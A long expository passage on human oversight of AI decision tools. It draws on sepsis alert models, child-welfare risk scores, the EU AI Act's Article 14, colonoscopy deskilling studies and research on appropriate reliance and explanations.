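People can also lose control when they have plenty of time. Shneiderman grants that people struggle to stay vigilant when they rarely have to act, and that they lose skills they may need when the automation fails. Better software can make both problems worse. A nurse who has seen forty correct alerts in a row may not check the next one carefully.

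In a small study, *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) showed how dull overseeing AI can be. They asked four groups of three experts in psychology or computer science to check an AI system's marks on 82 exam answers in 20 minutes, less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier looking for the AI system's known weaknesses or making sure that borderline answers got a fair mark. They said it would help to have a clear role, insight into how the system reached its marks, a meaningful contribution to the work, and communication with other overseers and with the AI system itself.

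The wish for exchange is close to a view that Shneiderman rejects. He attributes it to Johnson and colleagues (2014), who suggested that computers can be teammates, collaborators or "co-active partners". The idea appeals to a tired supervisor because a good colleague admits to being unsure, notices when you are overloaded and warns you before handing over a difficult case. Most software does none of this, and a person it alerts only in emergencies has to work out the situation from scratch each time.

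Shneiderman replies that people and computers are different, and that computers should support human activities in ways that reduce workload, raise performance and keep responsibility clear. The drone experiment gives his view some support, because participants held the AI system and its developer equally responsible for the crash, as if the software were a moral agent. Faas and colleagues worry that people who see a system this way may assume that its recommendations already reflect moral considerations.

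Much of the dispute is about the word "teammate". A sepsis program that displays "cannot score" when the blood results are too old makes its limits clear, as a good colleague would, and Shneiderman would have no reason to object. The disagreement has practical consequences when a system is allowed to redistribute work. Suppose the program detects that the nurse is behind and starts handling the low-risk patients alone. A human colleague might do the same and be thanked, but would be accountable for any mistake. When the program does it, part of the nurse's job is automated mid-shift without anyone deciding that it should be. Shneiderman's position seems safer here. The program can propose the change, and the nurse or a senior colleague can decide.

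### Do people catch the errors?

Many governments rely on people to catch algorithms' mistakes. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, fourteen emphasised that officials must keep their discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement. Green uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgement when an algorithm makes a particular prediction, such as when a judge reads a defendant's risk score.

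Green argues that most of the evidence shows people oversee algorithms badly. Police in London believed that matches from a live facial recognition system were correct three times as often as they were. Judges in several parts of the United States made the opposite mistake, often overriding recommendations to release defendants. They also treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Training reduces people's tendency to defer to automation but doesn't remove it.

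Green also gives a reason to expect these results, drawing on Bainbridge's 1983 work on the ironies of automation. Organisations adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to check its predictions, which can be harder than making the predictions.

A study of child-welfare workers had more encouraging results. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline staff decide whether to investigate reports of child neglect or abuse. From August 2016, a tool gave them a risk score from 1 to 20, based on public records about the family. If the predicted risk that a child would be removed from home was 18 or more, the screen labelled the case a "mandatory" investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close it. The county later discovered that a technical fault had fed the model wrong inputs, making some families' scores too high or too low.

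*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compares the score each worker saw with the score the model should have produced. The data covered 11,802 reports from before and after the tool arrived. Workers investigated about 45% of reports in both periods, but their choices followed the model's scores more closely after the tool arrived.

The workers didn't blindly follow the wrong scores either. When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of the families whose score should have been higher, and around 30% of the others. Their choices seem to have been good. Among the families they investigated in this range, the agency later provided services to more than half of those whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the rest.

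Workers were less successful with scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all cases labelled mandatory, and still investigated 57% of those mislabelled as mandatory. Some of these families may have needed an investigation for other reasons, and De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that workers have to consider more than risk. But a needless investigation is a serious intrusion on a family, and the family never sees the score.

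The result is weaker evidence against Green than it first appears, because a "wrong" score here means one that differs from what the same model would have calculated with the right inputs. The workers were well placed to notice lost data, since they had heard the call and could open the original records, which still held it. The study doesn't show whether they could tell when the model had all the data and still assessed a family incorrectly.

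De-Arteaga and colleagues think human control worked partly because the workers had the underlying records, time to read them and experience of deciding without a score. They leave open whether staff hired after the tool arrived would do as well or would need training to use other sources of data. Creating the same conditions for the sepsis system would mean giving nurses easy access to the original measurements and regular practice at assessing patients unaided.

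Green accepts that better design may help too. People can make better use of advice if they have to make a preliminary decision before seeing it. This approach would suit a doctor examining a mole, but not a nurse answering a sepsis alert, because the alert is the reason the nurse is looking at the patient.

Green also objects that a promise of human oversight can make a bad tool seem acceptable and shift the blame to whoever used it. This objection would stand even if people were good at catching errors. After police in Detroit arrested a man based on a false facial recognition match, the technology companies and the police chief all blamed the investigators, yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the chief and the companies more responsible because they chose to introduce the system.

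Wisconsin's supreme court allowed judges to consult a risk score in sentencing, then upheld one man's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green observes that a score is useless if it must never change a decision.

Green proposes that before an agency uses an algorithm, it should have to justify it in writing, with evidence that the planned human oversight works, and the public should be able to review and approve that justification. This is slow and expensive, and some agencies would give up on useful software. But it puts the burden on the people who choose the system, whereas a rule that "a human makes the final decision" puts it on a caseworker with 400 claims to get through.

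### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, education, credit and policing. Most of the oversight duties in Article 14 fall on the provider, the company that develops the system or puts it on the market under its own name, rather than on the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

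The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text as amended in July 2026. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The safeguards must be in proportion to the system's risks, its autonomy and its setting. The provider can build them into the product, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. As far as is appropriate, the people assigned to oversee the system must be able to:

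- understand what it can and can't do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour;
- remain aware that they may rely on its output automatically or too much;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe halt.

For systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law can waive this rule if it would be disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum, where a false match can lead to someone being detained.

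The list comes close to a definition of human control. It is more demanding than the rules against "solely" automated decisions that Green criticises, because a person who merely signs the output wouldn't satisfy it. Its weakest item is the requirement that the provider help people remain aware of their tendency to over-rely on automation. Green's evidence is that people keep deferring to automation even after training and explicit instructions to check it.

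Article 14 of the EU's AI Act does not specify how many errors an overseer should catch. A provider of sepsis software could supply clear instructions, an override and a stop button without finding out whether nurses notice a wrong score. Technical standards meant to help providers comply are late. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, cites that delay as one reason for postponing the rules.

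Article 14 doesn't apply to anyone yet. The start date for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, has moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). AI in products that already come under EU safety law, such as medical devices, has until 2 August 2028. A sepsis warning would probably fall into this later group.

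If a system is already on the market or in use before the relevant date, the rules apply only once its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A private company could therefore keep using an applicant-ranking tool from early 2027 without Article 14 ever applying to it, as long as the tool's design does not change significantly.

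## Reliability and safety

Engineers treat reliability and safety as separate properties. Reliability means a system consistently performs as specified under the conditions of use. Safety means keeping the risk of harm acceptably low, including when the system or its user makes a mistake. For example, a nurse who can override sepsis software still needs it to be right most of the time, and patients need protection when the nurse and the software are both wrong.

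### How a system can have one without the other

Suppose a hospital specifies that its sepsis software must flag at least 80% of the patients who develop sepsis. In a typical month 50 patients do, 10 of them over the age of 80. The software flags 37 of the 40 younger patients but only 3 of the 10 older ones, perhaps because older people can have a serious infection without a fever. It has flagged 40 of the 50, so it meets its specification, and it may do so every month. The software is reliable, but it is dangerous for patients over 80. The specification should have set a minimum for each age group.

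An unreliable tool can also be safe. If a program proposes antibiotic doses and gets one in ten wrong, few patients will be harmed as long as a pharmacist recalculates every dose before the drug leaves the pharmacy. But the safety comes from the pharmacist and lasts only while they really check each dose.

Reliability can also fade when conditions change. Shneiderman gives the example of Google Flu Trends, a website that predicted flu outbreaks. It worked well at first, but not for long, because its programmers hadn't anticipated changes in search algorithms and in people's behaviour. Google eventually withdrew it. Something similar may have happened at the University of Michigan in April 2020. According to *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, the university paused its sepsis alerts three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses said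 there were too many. The model may have been less accurate for the new mix of patients, but even accurate alerts can disrupt a ward that is short of staff.

Shneiderman's definitions of reliability and safety describe what people should do, whereas the engineering definitions describe the result. He ties reliability to the technical practices of the team that builds a system, and safety to the way managers run the organisation. Trustworthiness, his third goal, comes from independent oversight. He isn't trying to replace the everyday meanings of reliability and safety, which he thinks are clear enough.

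His approach is practical because an inspector can check today whether a hospital keeps logs, whereas serious failures are so rare that the hospital might wait years to learn from its patients' outcomes that a tool is unsafe. But a company can adopt every practice and still sell a poor model. The approach also divides the work too sharply between designers and managers. The lockout on a painkiller pump is a technical feature that exists purely for safety, and a designer who left safety to the managers might never build it.

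### Why most alarms are false

Sepsis software can look accurate even when most of its alarms are false. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients develop sepsis. Software with a sensitivity of 80% flags 80% of the patients with sepsis, so it raises 40 true alarms and misses 10 patients. If its specificity is 90%, it also wrongly flags 10% of the 950 patients without sepsis, which adds 95 false alarms. Only 40 of the 135 alarms, about 30%, are correct.

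The share is so low because patients without sepsis outnumber those with it by 19 to 1. If *p* is the proportion of patients who develop sepsis, then:

share of alarms that are right = (*p* × sensitivity) ÷ [*p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity)]

The formula shows a designer which improvements would help most.

| Per 1,000 patients | True alarms | False alarms | Missed patients | Alarms that are right |
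|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original software | 40 | 95 | 10 | 30% |
| Sensitivity raised to 90% | 45 | 95 | 5 | 32% |
| Specificity raised to 95% | 40 | about 48 | 10 | 46% |
| Original software where only 20 patients develop sepsis | 16 | 98 | 4 | 14% |

Raising the sensitivity halves the number of missed patients but hardly changes the share of alarms that are correct. The specificity would have to reach almost 96% for half the alarms to be correct. The last row shows that the same software is much less useful on a ward where sepsis is rarer, so the designer should state the expected share of correct alarms for each ward rather than print a single figure in the brochure.

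Whether 30% is acceptable depends on what happens after an alarm. If a nurse spends ten minutes checking each flagged patient, the 135 alarms take 22.5 hours, or about 34 minutes for each case of sepsis found. That is a modest amount of time to spend catching a life-threatening illness, if the ward has the staff. If every alarm led straight to antibiotics, 95 patients would receive drugs they didn't need. The designer therefore has to specify the response along with the alarm, and make its first step quick and harmless.

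To protect the ten patients the software misses, the hospital has to keep some routine check that doesn't depend on the score. Only about 1% of the patients without an alarm have sepsis, so staff will find the lack of an alarm reassuring and may stop looking for it.

Too many false alarms can also make a sensitive tool useless. *Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis* describes an emergency department where an earlier alert had raised so many false alarms that clinicians disengaged from it. To avoid the same problem with the replacement, the developers chose a threshold that reached 76% sensitivity, although they had aimed for 80%.

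### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic patient records, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published an independent test covering more than 38,000 hospital stays. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports the results. The model flagged 18% of hospitalised patients but missed 67% of those who had sepsis (1,709 of 2,552). These figures imply only about 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis.

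Staff gave timely antibiotics to about 60% of the 1,709 patients the model missed, which left roughly 680 with neither an alert nor timely treatment. Most of the sepsis patients the model did flag were also already getting timely antibiotics. Only 183 were not, so at most about one in 38 of all the patients it flagged could have benefited from the alert.

Epic replied that the researchers had set a low threshold, which produces more false alarms. It also cited a study of 11,500 patients in South Carolina in which mortality among sepsis patients was 4% lower with its system. The objection to the threshold is weak, because the researchers used a score of 6 and Epic itself recommended between 5 and 8, according to *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024). A higher threshold would also have missed even more patients. Epic's point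 about mortality is fairer, since a test of accuracy can't show whether patients lived longer.

The two sides also disagreed about what counts as sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but relied on imprecise billing codes. Epic had also dated the start of sepsis from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics, and a model trained on such data learns to predict what clinicians have already noticed.

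Kamran and colleagues used 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan to test how much this mattered. They measured the model's AUROC, which is the probability that it gives a patient with sepsis a higher score than a patient without it. A perfect model scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sepsis patients flagged | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
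| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before staff ordered any test or treatment suggesting sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The model appeared accurate when it could use the clinicians' own orders, but did no better than chance when it couldn't. A hospital that saw only the first row would have bought a tool whose alerts mostly gave doctors information they already had. The problem wasn't limited to Michigan. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, combined results from 11 sites and found an AUROC of 0.65, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

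Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 visits and admissions at four US health systems (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). It outperformed the first version at all four, with AUROCs from 0.82 to 0.92. Counting only predictions made before clinicians had acted on a suspicion of sepsis lowered the range only slightly, to 0.80 to 0.90.

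Most alarms were still false. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of the flagged patients had sepsis. MetroHealth in Cleveland had the highest AUROC, 0.92, but only 20% of its alarms were correct. Oregon Health & Science University had a lower AUROC, 0.85, but 26% of its alarms were correct because sepsis was more than three times as common among its patients. The threshold needed to catch 60% of cases also varied, from a score of 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have missed many more patients with sepsis.

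The software still gives almost no protection to patients who develop sepsis in their first hour, before they have a blood count. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from that hour if there is no blood count, because those scores vary too much. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded these patients, who made up between 10% and 30% of all sepsis cases, depending on the site. At Michigan, which had the largest share, including them lowers the software's sensitivity from 60% to about 42%.

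The study didn't examine whether the new version saves lives. As of August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, and more than 100 healthcare organisations still had the first version.

### Five practices for the team

*Governance Structures for Human-Centered AI* (Shneiderman, 2020) lists five practices for people who build a system, and most of them address something that went wrong with Epic's model.

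**Audit trails** record what the system did, like an aircraft's flight recorder, so that analysts can reconstruct failures and near misses. After flash crashes, in which automated trading lost billions of dollars within minutes, market managers could often repair the damage because they had logs of the trades. A hospital can't undo a missed infection, but it can find out whether the score was too low or the alert came too late if the software records each score, the measurements behind it, the model version and the nurse's response.

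Shneiderman's second practice is a **software engineering workflow** adapted to machine learning, with more effort on users' requirements and on collecting, cleaning and labelling data. Labelling was a weak point of Epic's first model, which used billing codes to identify sepsis. If clinicians had compared a few hundred of these codes with the patients' notes before release, they might have noticed that the codes did not reliably show who had sepsis and when.

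Verification and validation testing means running the system on many benchmark tasks, with separate data for each setting. Epic developed its first model on data from three health systems, and the model was less accurate elsewhere. A sensible requirement is that each hospital run the software silently on its own patients and choose its own alert threshold before any nurse sees an alert.

**Bias testing** compares errors between groups and would have exposed the problem with the over-80s. Wong and colleagues tested Epic's second version this way and found no major gaps by age, sex, race or ethnicity that suggested bias. But those categories don't single out patients without an early blood count, so designers should also compare groups that differ in the care they receive, such as patients who arrive at night or wait longest for a test.

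Shneiderman includes explainable user interfaces because they help users and also make it easier for developers to find errors and odd data. Epic's first model used antibiotic orders as an input. If the screen had listed the reasons for each score, a doctor could have seen the risk go up just after ordering antibiotics and told the developers that the model was basing its scores partly on doctors' own decisions.

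### Five practices for the organisation

The other five practices are for managers. **Leadership commitment** means that senior people keep saying that safety matters, fund it and deal openly with failures. **Hiring and training** should reflect that commitment, with job advertisements that mention safety and regular practice at handling failures. The ward could, for example, run a drill in which the sepsis software goes down for a night shift.

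Organisations should also report failures and near misses extensively. Shneiderman cites models such as NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System and the US Food and Drug Administration's public database of adverse events. *Ethical and Legal Implications of Implementing AI in Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* says that reporting mustn't become a significant extra burden on clinicians. For a false alarm, one tap on the alert may be enough. A missed case is harder to report because there is no alert to tap, so somebody has to search the records each month for sepsis patients the software never flagged.

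**Internal review boards** meet regularly to discuss these reports and future plans. Some evidence from Michigan suggests that they can work. Karandeep Singh, who co-led the 2021 study, had chaired a hospital committee on machine learning and become curious about suppliers that revealed little about their tools' performance. The hospital had licensed Epic's model but had no independent evidence that it worked.

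The last practice is **alignment with industry standards**, which includes taking part in the bodies that write them. Shneiderman also points to maturity models, which grade how well an organisation controls its own software development.

Shneiderman presents the recommendations as a starting point that others should test and refine. He draws on long experience in aviation and hospitals, but doesn't compare AI developers that follow the ten practices with those that don't.

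### Will competing firms pay for this?

Critics object that AI develops too quickly for most software teams to carry out the technical practices. They also expect managers to lose interest in safety quickly when under pressure from deadlines, budgets and competitors.

Shneiderman replies that the practices are worth the effort. Audit trails take work at first, but they reduce failures and therefore injuries, damage and costs. Companies that stop releasing partly tested software will have better products. To keep managers from losing interest, he suggests annual safety reports with standard measures and independent oversight. He accepts that some organisations may take years to mature.

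The claim that safety is good for business is convincing when the company that neglects safety also suffers the consequences. An airline that crashes a plane loses the plane and many of its customers. But when software fails to detect a patient's sepsis, the patient and the hospital suffer first, and the supplier may never hear about it. Hospitals also can't reward a better product if they can't tell which one is better, and hundreds adopted Epic's first model before anyone had published an independent test. Shneiderman's suggestion of standard measures is the stronger part of his reply because it would let buyers compare products.

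Epic's second version corrected several faults that outside researchers had criticised, which suggests that publishing such findings can lead a supplier to improve its product. But those researchers worked at hospitals with the staff and data to run such a study, which small hospitals usually lack. A small hospital would have to insist on test results from similar hospitals, and decline to buy the product without them.

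### When doctors get used to the help

Staff at Michigan treated many of the patients the software missed. That safeguard could weaken if staff become worse at noticing illness as they get used to relying on the software.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for this effect among doctors who examine the bowel with a camera to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Four Polish centres introduced such software at the end of 2021 as part of a trial. From then on, the date of the examination determined whether the software was on, so the same doctors sometimes worked with it and sometimes without.

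Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced (795 patients) with those done without it in the three months after (648 patients). They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the introduction, to give the doctors time to get used to the software. All 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

Before the AI software was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients. After its introduction, they found one in 22.4% of patients when working without it. The fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained significant after adjustment for patients' age and sex. If AI caused the fall, the doctors would miss an adenoma they would previously have found in about 60 of every 1,000 patients.

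With the software on, the rate was 25.3%. A hospital that compared only the days with and without AI would conclude that the software had raised the rate by three percentage points, even though the doctors did no better with it than they had before it arrived. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some published trials may have overstated the benefits of AI for this reason.

The fall has other possible explanations. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. Busier doctors may look less carefully, and the study has no data on how long they spent looking. The two centres with the highest detection rates at the start also had the largest falls, which could be partly chance. The number of advanced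 adenomas, which matter most for cancer, found per examination didn't change. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, advises caution about concluding that AI alone caused the decline. Budzyń and colleagues later described their study as a way to generate hypotheses.

A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI and found no lasting loss of skill. The researchers counted patients with at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, a less precise measure than counting adenomas because it relies on the doctor's estimate of size.

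| Patients with a polyp of at least 5 mm | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the improvement among less experienced doctors while they used AI was statistically significant. These doctors were also gaining experience during the trial, which could have hidden some loss of skill, and several of them did few examinations in the last phase.

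The two results may be compatible. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using the software altogether by the last phase, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may disappear once the software has gone. In that case, the Polish doctors kept their skill but searched less actively. That would still be a safety problem, because when hospital software fails, the people who have to work without it were using it the day before.

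*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues, 2025), a published response to the Polish study, argues that it isn't necessarily harmful for doctors to practise a task less when software does it well, since they can focus on other things, but that it becomes unsafe if nobody preserves the skills needed when the software is absent or wrong. It recommends regular work with the AI switched off, and separate audits of performance with and without it.

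The audits look like the better safeguard. The Polish doctors already did nearly half of their examinations with the software off, and their detection rate still fell. If AI caused the decline, practice without it wasn't enough to prevent it. The centres knew about the decline only because they had figures from before the software arrived. The hospital should therefore record how quickly staff treat sepsis before it switches on the sepsis alerts. Afterwards, it can check every few months whether patients whom the software misses are waiting longer for antibiotics than similar patients did before.

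## Trustworthiness and justified reliance

Even well-tested sepsis software is sometimes wrong, so nurses have to judge whether to act on each alert. This involves reliance and trustworthiness as well as trust, though people often treat it as a question of trust alone.

A common definition of trust, from Lee and See (2004), is the attitude that somebody or something will help a person achieve their goals when they are uncertain and vulnerable. Reliance is an action, such as starting antibiotics because the software recommended them. Trustworthiness is a property of the system, which can deserve trust even if nobody trusts it.

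### Why more trust is the wrong goal

A person can rely on advice without trusting the adviser. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, give the example of a customer who distrusts a bank adviser but decides that following the advice is still the best option. People also sometimes trust an adviser in general but reject one recommendation.

Much of the earlier research that Schemmer and colleagues review aimed to increase how much advice people accept. That goal makes sense if the advice is always right, or if the adviser earns a bonus for sales. But if the advice is sometimes wrong, a user who simply trusts it more will also accept more of the errors.

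*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with the help of suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, and inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. A real product would probably make fewer mistakes, but its users might also be less prepared for them.

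Trust is also a weak predictor of what people do. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who trusted the AI system more also agreed with it more, but trust accounted for only about 18% of the variation in agreement. Participants who used the underlying evidence in their decisions tended to trust the system less. One explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". Designers who try to remove such distrust might also lead people to stop checking the system's claims.

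Trust experiments may not measure trust. Vereschak, Bailly and Caramiaux (2021), in *How to Evaluate Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, surveyed 83 papers and found that the experiments didn't fully reflect the usual elements of trust: an attitude, positive expectations and vulnerability. They recommend giving participants something to lose. A nurse who rates the sepsis software highly after a demonstration has risked nothing, so her rating may show only that she likes the interface.

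Designers should aim for justified reliance, in which users follow advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Trust then matters only as far as it helps or hinders justified reliance.

### Oversight from outside

For Shneiderman, trustworthiness comes from independent oversight. In a viewpoint for Communications of the ACM, he recommends five forms of it for each industry.

The first is government regulation. Many industry leaders and policymakers fear that it would limit innovation, but Shneiderman replies that careful regulation accelerated innovation in car safety and fuel efficiency. Accounting firms, which already certify companies' financial statements, could audit AI projects too. Insurance companies could set conditions for covering a system, just as they have long required building owners to follow building codes. Campaign groups and other non-governmental organisations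 can press companies to fix their products. Finally, professional organisations and research institutes can develop standards and study failures.

At the hospital, an auditor might use the software's audit trail to check whether nurses answered the alerts, and an insurer might refuse cover until the hospital had tested the software on its own patients.

Most of the evidence for these proposals comes from other industries. The best evidence from AI itself concerns a campaign group, the Algorithmic Justice League, which got large technology companies to reduce racial and gender bias in their facial recognition products within two years. According to Shneiderman, its pressure also influenced leading companies' decisions in spring 2020 to stop selling such products to police.

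Sceptics warn that industry experts and leaders often dominate professional organisations and may push for weaker standards. Shneiderman takes this seriously and adds that leading companies often have far more money, computing systems and data than academic research centres. He recommends diverse participation and open reporting, for example through a public database of AI incidents.

These remedies would help, but they don't change who pays for standards work and audits. A supplier can send a salaried engineer to every meeting of a standards committee, while a nurse or a patient has to find the time. Audits have a similar weakness, because the company under audit normally pays the auditor. Shneiderman sees the close relationship between accounting firms and their clients' audit committees as an advantage, since it makes clients more likely to follow the auditors' advice, but that relationship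 also gives auditors a reason to be lenient. His examples of industry-supported research centres that could improve governance include OpenAI, which is now a leading seller of AI models.

Insurers are in a better position, because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. But they only learn about harms that lead to claims, and a family may never find out that software failed to flag a patient's sepsis.

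It seems better to treat oversight as evidence of trustworthiness than as its source. A well-built system deserves trust before anyone inspects it, but until then outsiders have little way of knowing that. Oversight also applies to the product as a whole, so a nurse can learn from a certificate that about 30% of the alarms are correct, but not whether the alarm for bed 12 is.

### Two measures of reliance

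Schemmer and colleagues measure how well people make that distinction. A person first judges a case alone, then sees the AI system's advice and gives a final answer. The two measures cover only cases where the first judgement and the advice differ and one of them is right:

- **Relative AI reliance** is the share of cases with a wrong first judgement and right advice in which the person switches to the advice.
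- **Relative self-reliance** is the share of cases with a right first judgement and wrong advice in which the person holds firm.

Suppose a doctor and an AI system each decide whether 100 patients have an infection.

| Doctor's first judgement | AI advice | Cases | Final answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 50 | 50 |
| Wrong | Right | 30 | 21 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | 4 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 0 |
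| **Total** | | **100** | **75** |

Alone, the doctor is right in 60 cases and the AI system in 80. Together they get 75 right. The doctor's relative AI reliance is 70% (21 of 30), and their relative self-reliance is 40% (4 of 10).

If *a* is the first share and *s* the second, then:

right answers = 50 + 30*a* + 10*s*

The pair can achieve at most 90. If the doctor held firm in only 4 of the 10 cases, they would have to switch in at least 27 of the 30 to beat the AI system's 80. If the doctor still switched in only 21, they would have to hold firm in all 10.

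A simpler measure would make this doctor look much better, because the final answer matches the advice in 71 of the 80 cases where the advice is right, or 89%. But in 50 of those cases the doctor already had the right answer. Schemmer and colleagues leave out such cases because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI system or on their own judgement.

By this standard, reliance is appropriate only if the person and the AI system together outperform either one alone, which this doctor and software do not. The doctor would do better by accepting all the advice, but would then get wrong all ten cases that only a person could get right, and would no longer notice if the software deteriorated. The measures also give every error the same weight, although missing an infection is usually worse than an unnecessary blood test. A hospital should therefore calculate the measures separately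 for missed infections and false alarms.

Nobody can score 100% on both measures if the system's errors are random. Schemmer and colleagues point out that people can't recognise errors that follow no pattern, so a person would do best to always follow either their own judgement or the system, whichever is more accurate. Justified reliance depends on the person having information the system lacks, for example that the patient looks grey or that a sensor has come loose.

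Researchers haven't settled on how to measure appropriate reliance. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) found 22 studies that used objective measures of it, including over- and under-reliance. Seven studies reported that their attempts to improve it had a positive effect, five reported a negative effect and six reported no clear effect. Twenty of the 22 studies used novices, so they provide little evidence about experienced nurses.

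### Explanations and thinking first

Explanations were an early hope for improving reliance. If a system showed its reasons, users could spot the bad ones and reject the advice.

Schemmer and colleagues tested this with 200 people recruited online, each of whom judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. By design, the AI system's advice was wrong for half the reviews. For some participants, the screen also highlighted the words that had most influenced the advice.

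| | Advice only | Advice with highlighted words |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to right advice | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Held firm against wrong advice | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| Trust in the AI system (1 to 7) | 4.45 | 4.40 |

The highlighting helped people accept correct advice, although the result was only just statistically significant. It made no significant difference to how often they resisted incorrect advice. Trust hardly changed, so a survey of trust would not have shown the effect on behaviour.

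In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) suspected that people seldom examine each explanation and instead form a general impression of how competent the system is. They tested interfaces that made people think first. The 199 participants saw pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI system identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

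Some participants got no help, and others saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. In the three think-first designs, participants either made their own choice before seeing the suggestion, waited 30 seconds for it, or had to click to see it.

| Found the ingredient highest in carbohydrates | No AI | Explanation shown at once | Think first |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
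| Meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

When the AI system was wrong about a meal, participants who saw an explanation immediately accepted its choice of ingredient 64% of the time, compared with 48% for participants using the think-first designs. That is an improvement, but people without any AI still did far better on those meals.

Thinking first didn't improve accuracy across all the meals. The averages imply that when the AI system was right, participants found the right ingredient about 67% of the time with the think-first designs and 72% with immediate explanations. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) describes the same trade-off, with think-first designs reducing over-reliance but increasing under-reliance. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on which error does more harm. Thinking first also takes time. A 30-second wait before each of the 135 sepsis alarms in the earlier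 example would add more than an hour in total.

Buçinca and colleagues also found that participants who trusted the AI system more were more likely to accept its wrong choices of ingredient, but no more likely to accept its right ones. Participants gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. A company that chose its interface by customer satisfaction could easily choose one that does little to reduce over-reliance.

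The think-first designs also helped some people more than others. Among people who enjoy demanding mental work, the share of completely correct answers when the AI system was wrong rose from 2% with immediate explanations to 11% with the think-first designs. Among the others, it rose from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. Neither explanations nor a display of the system's confidence significantly affected the pair's performance.

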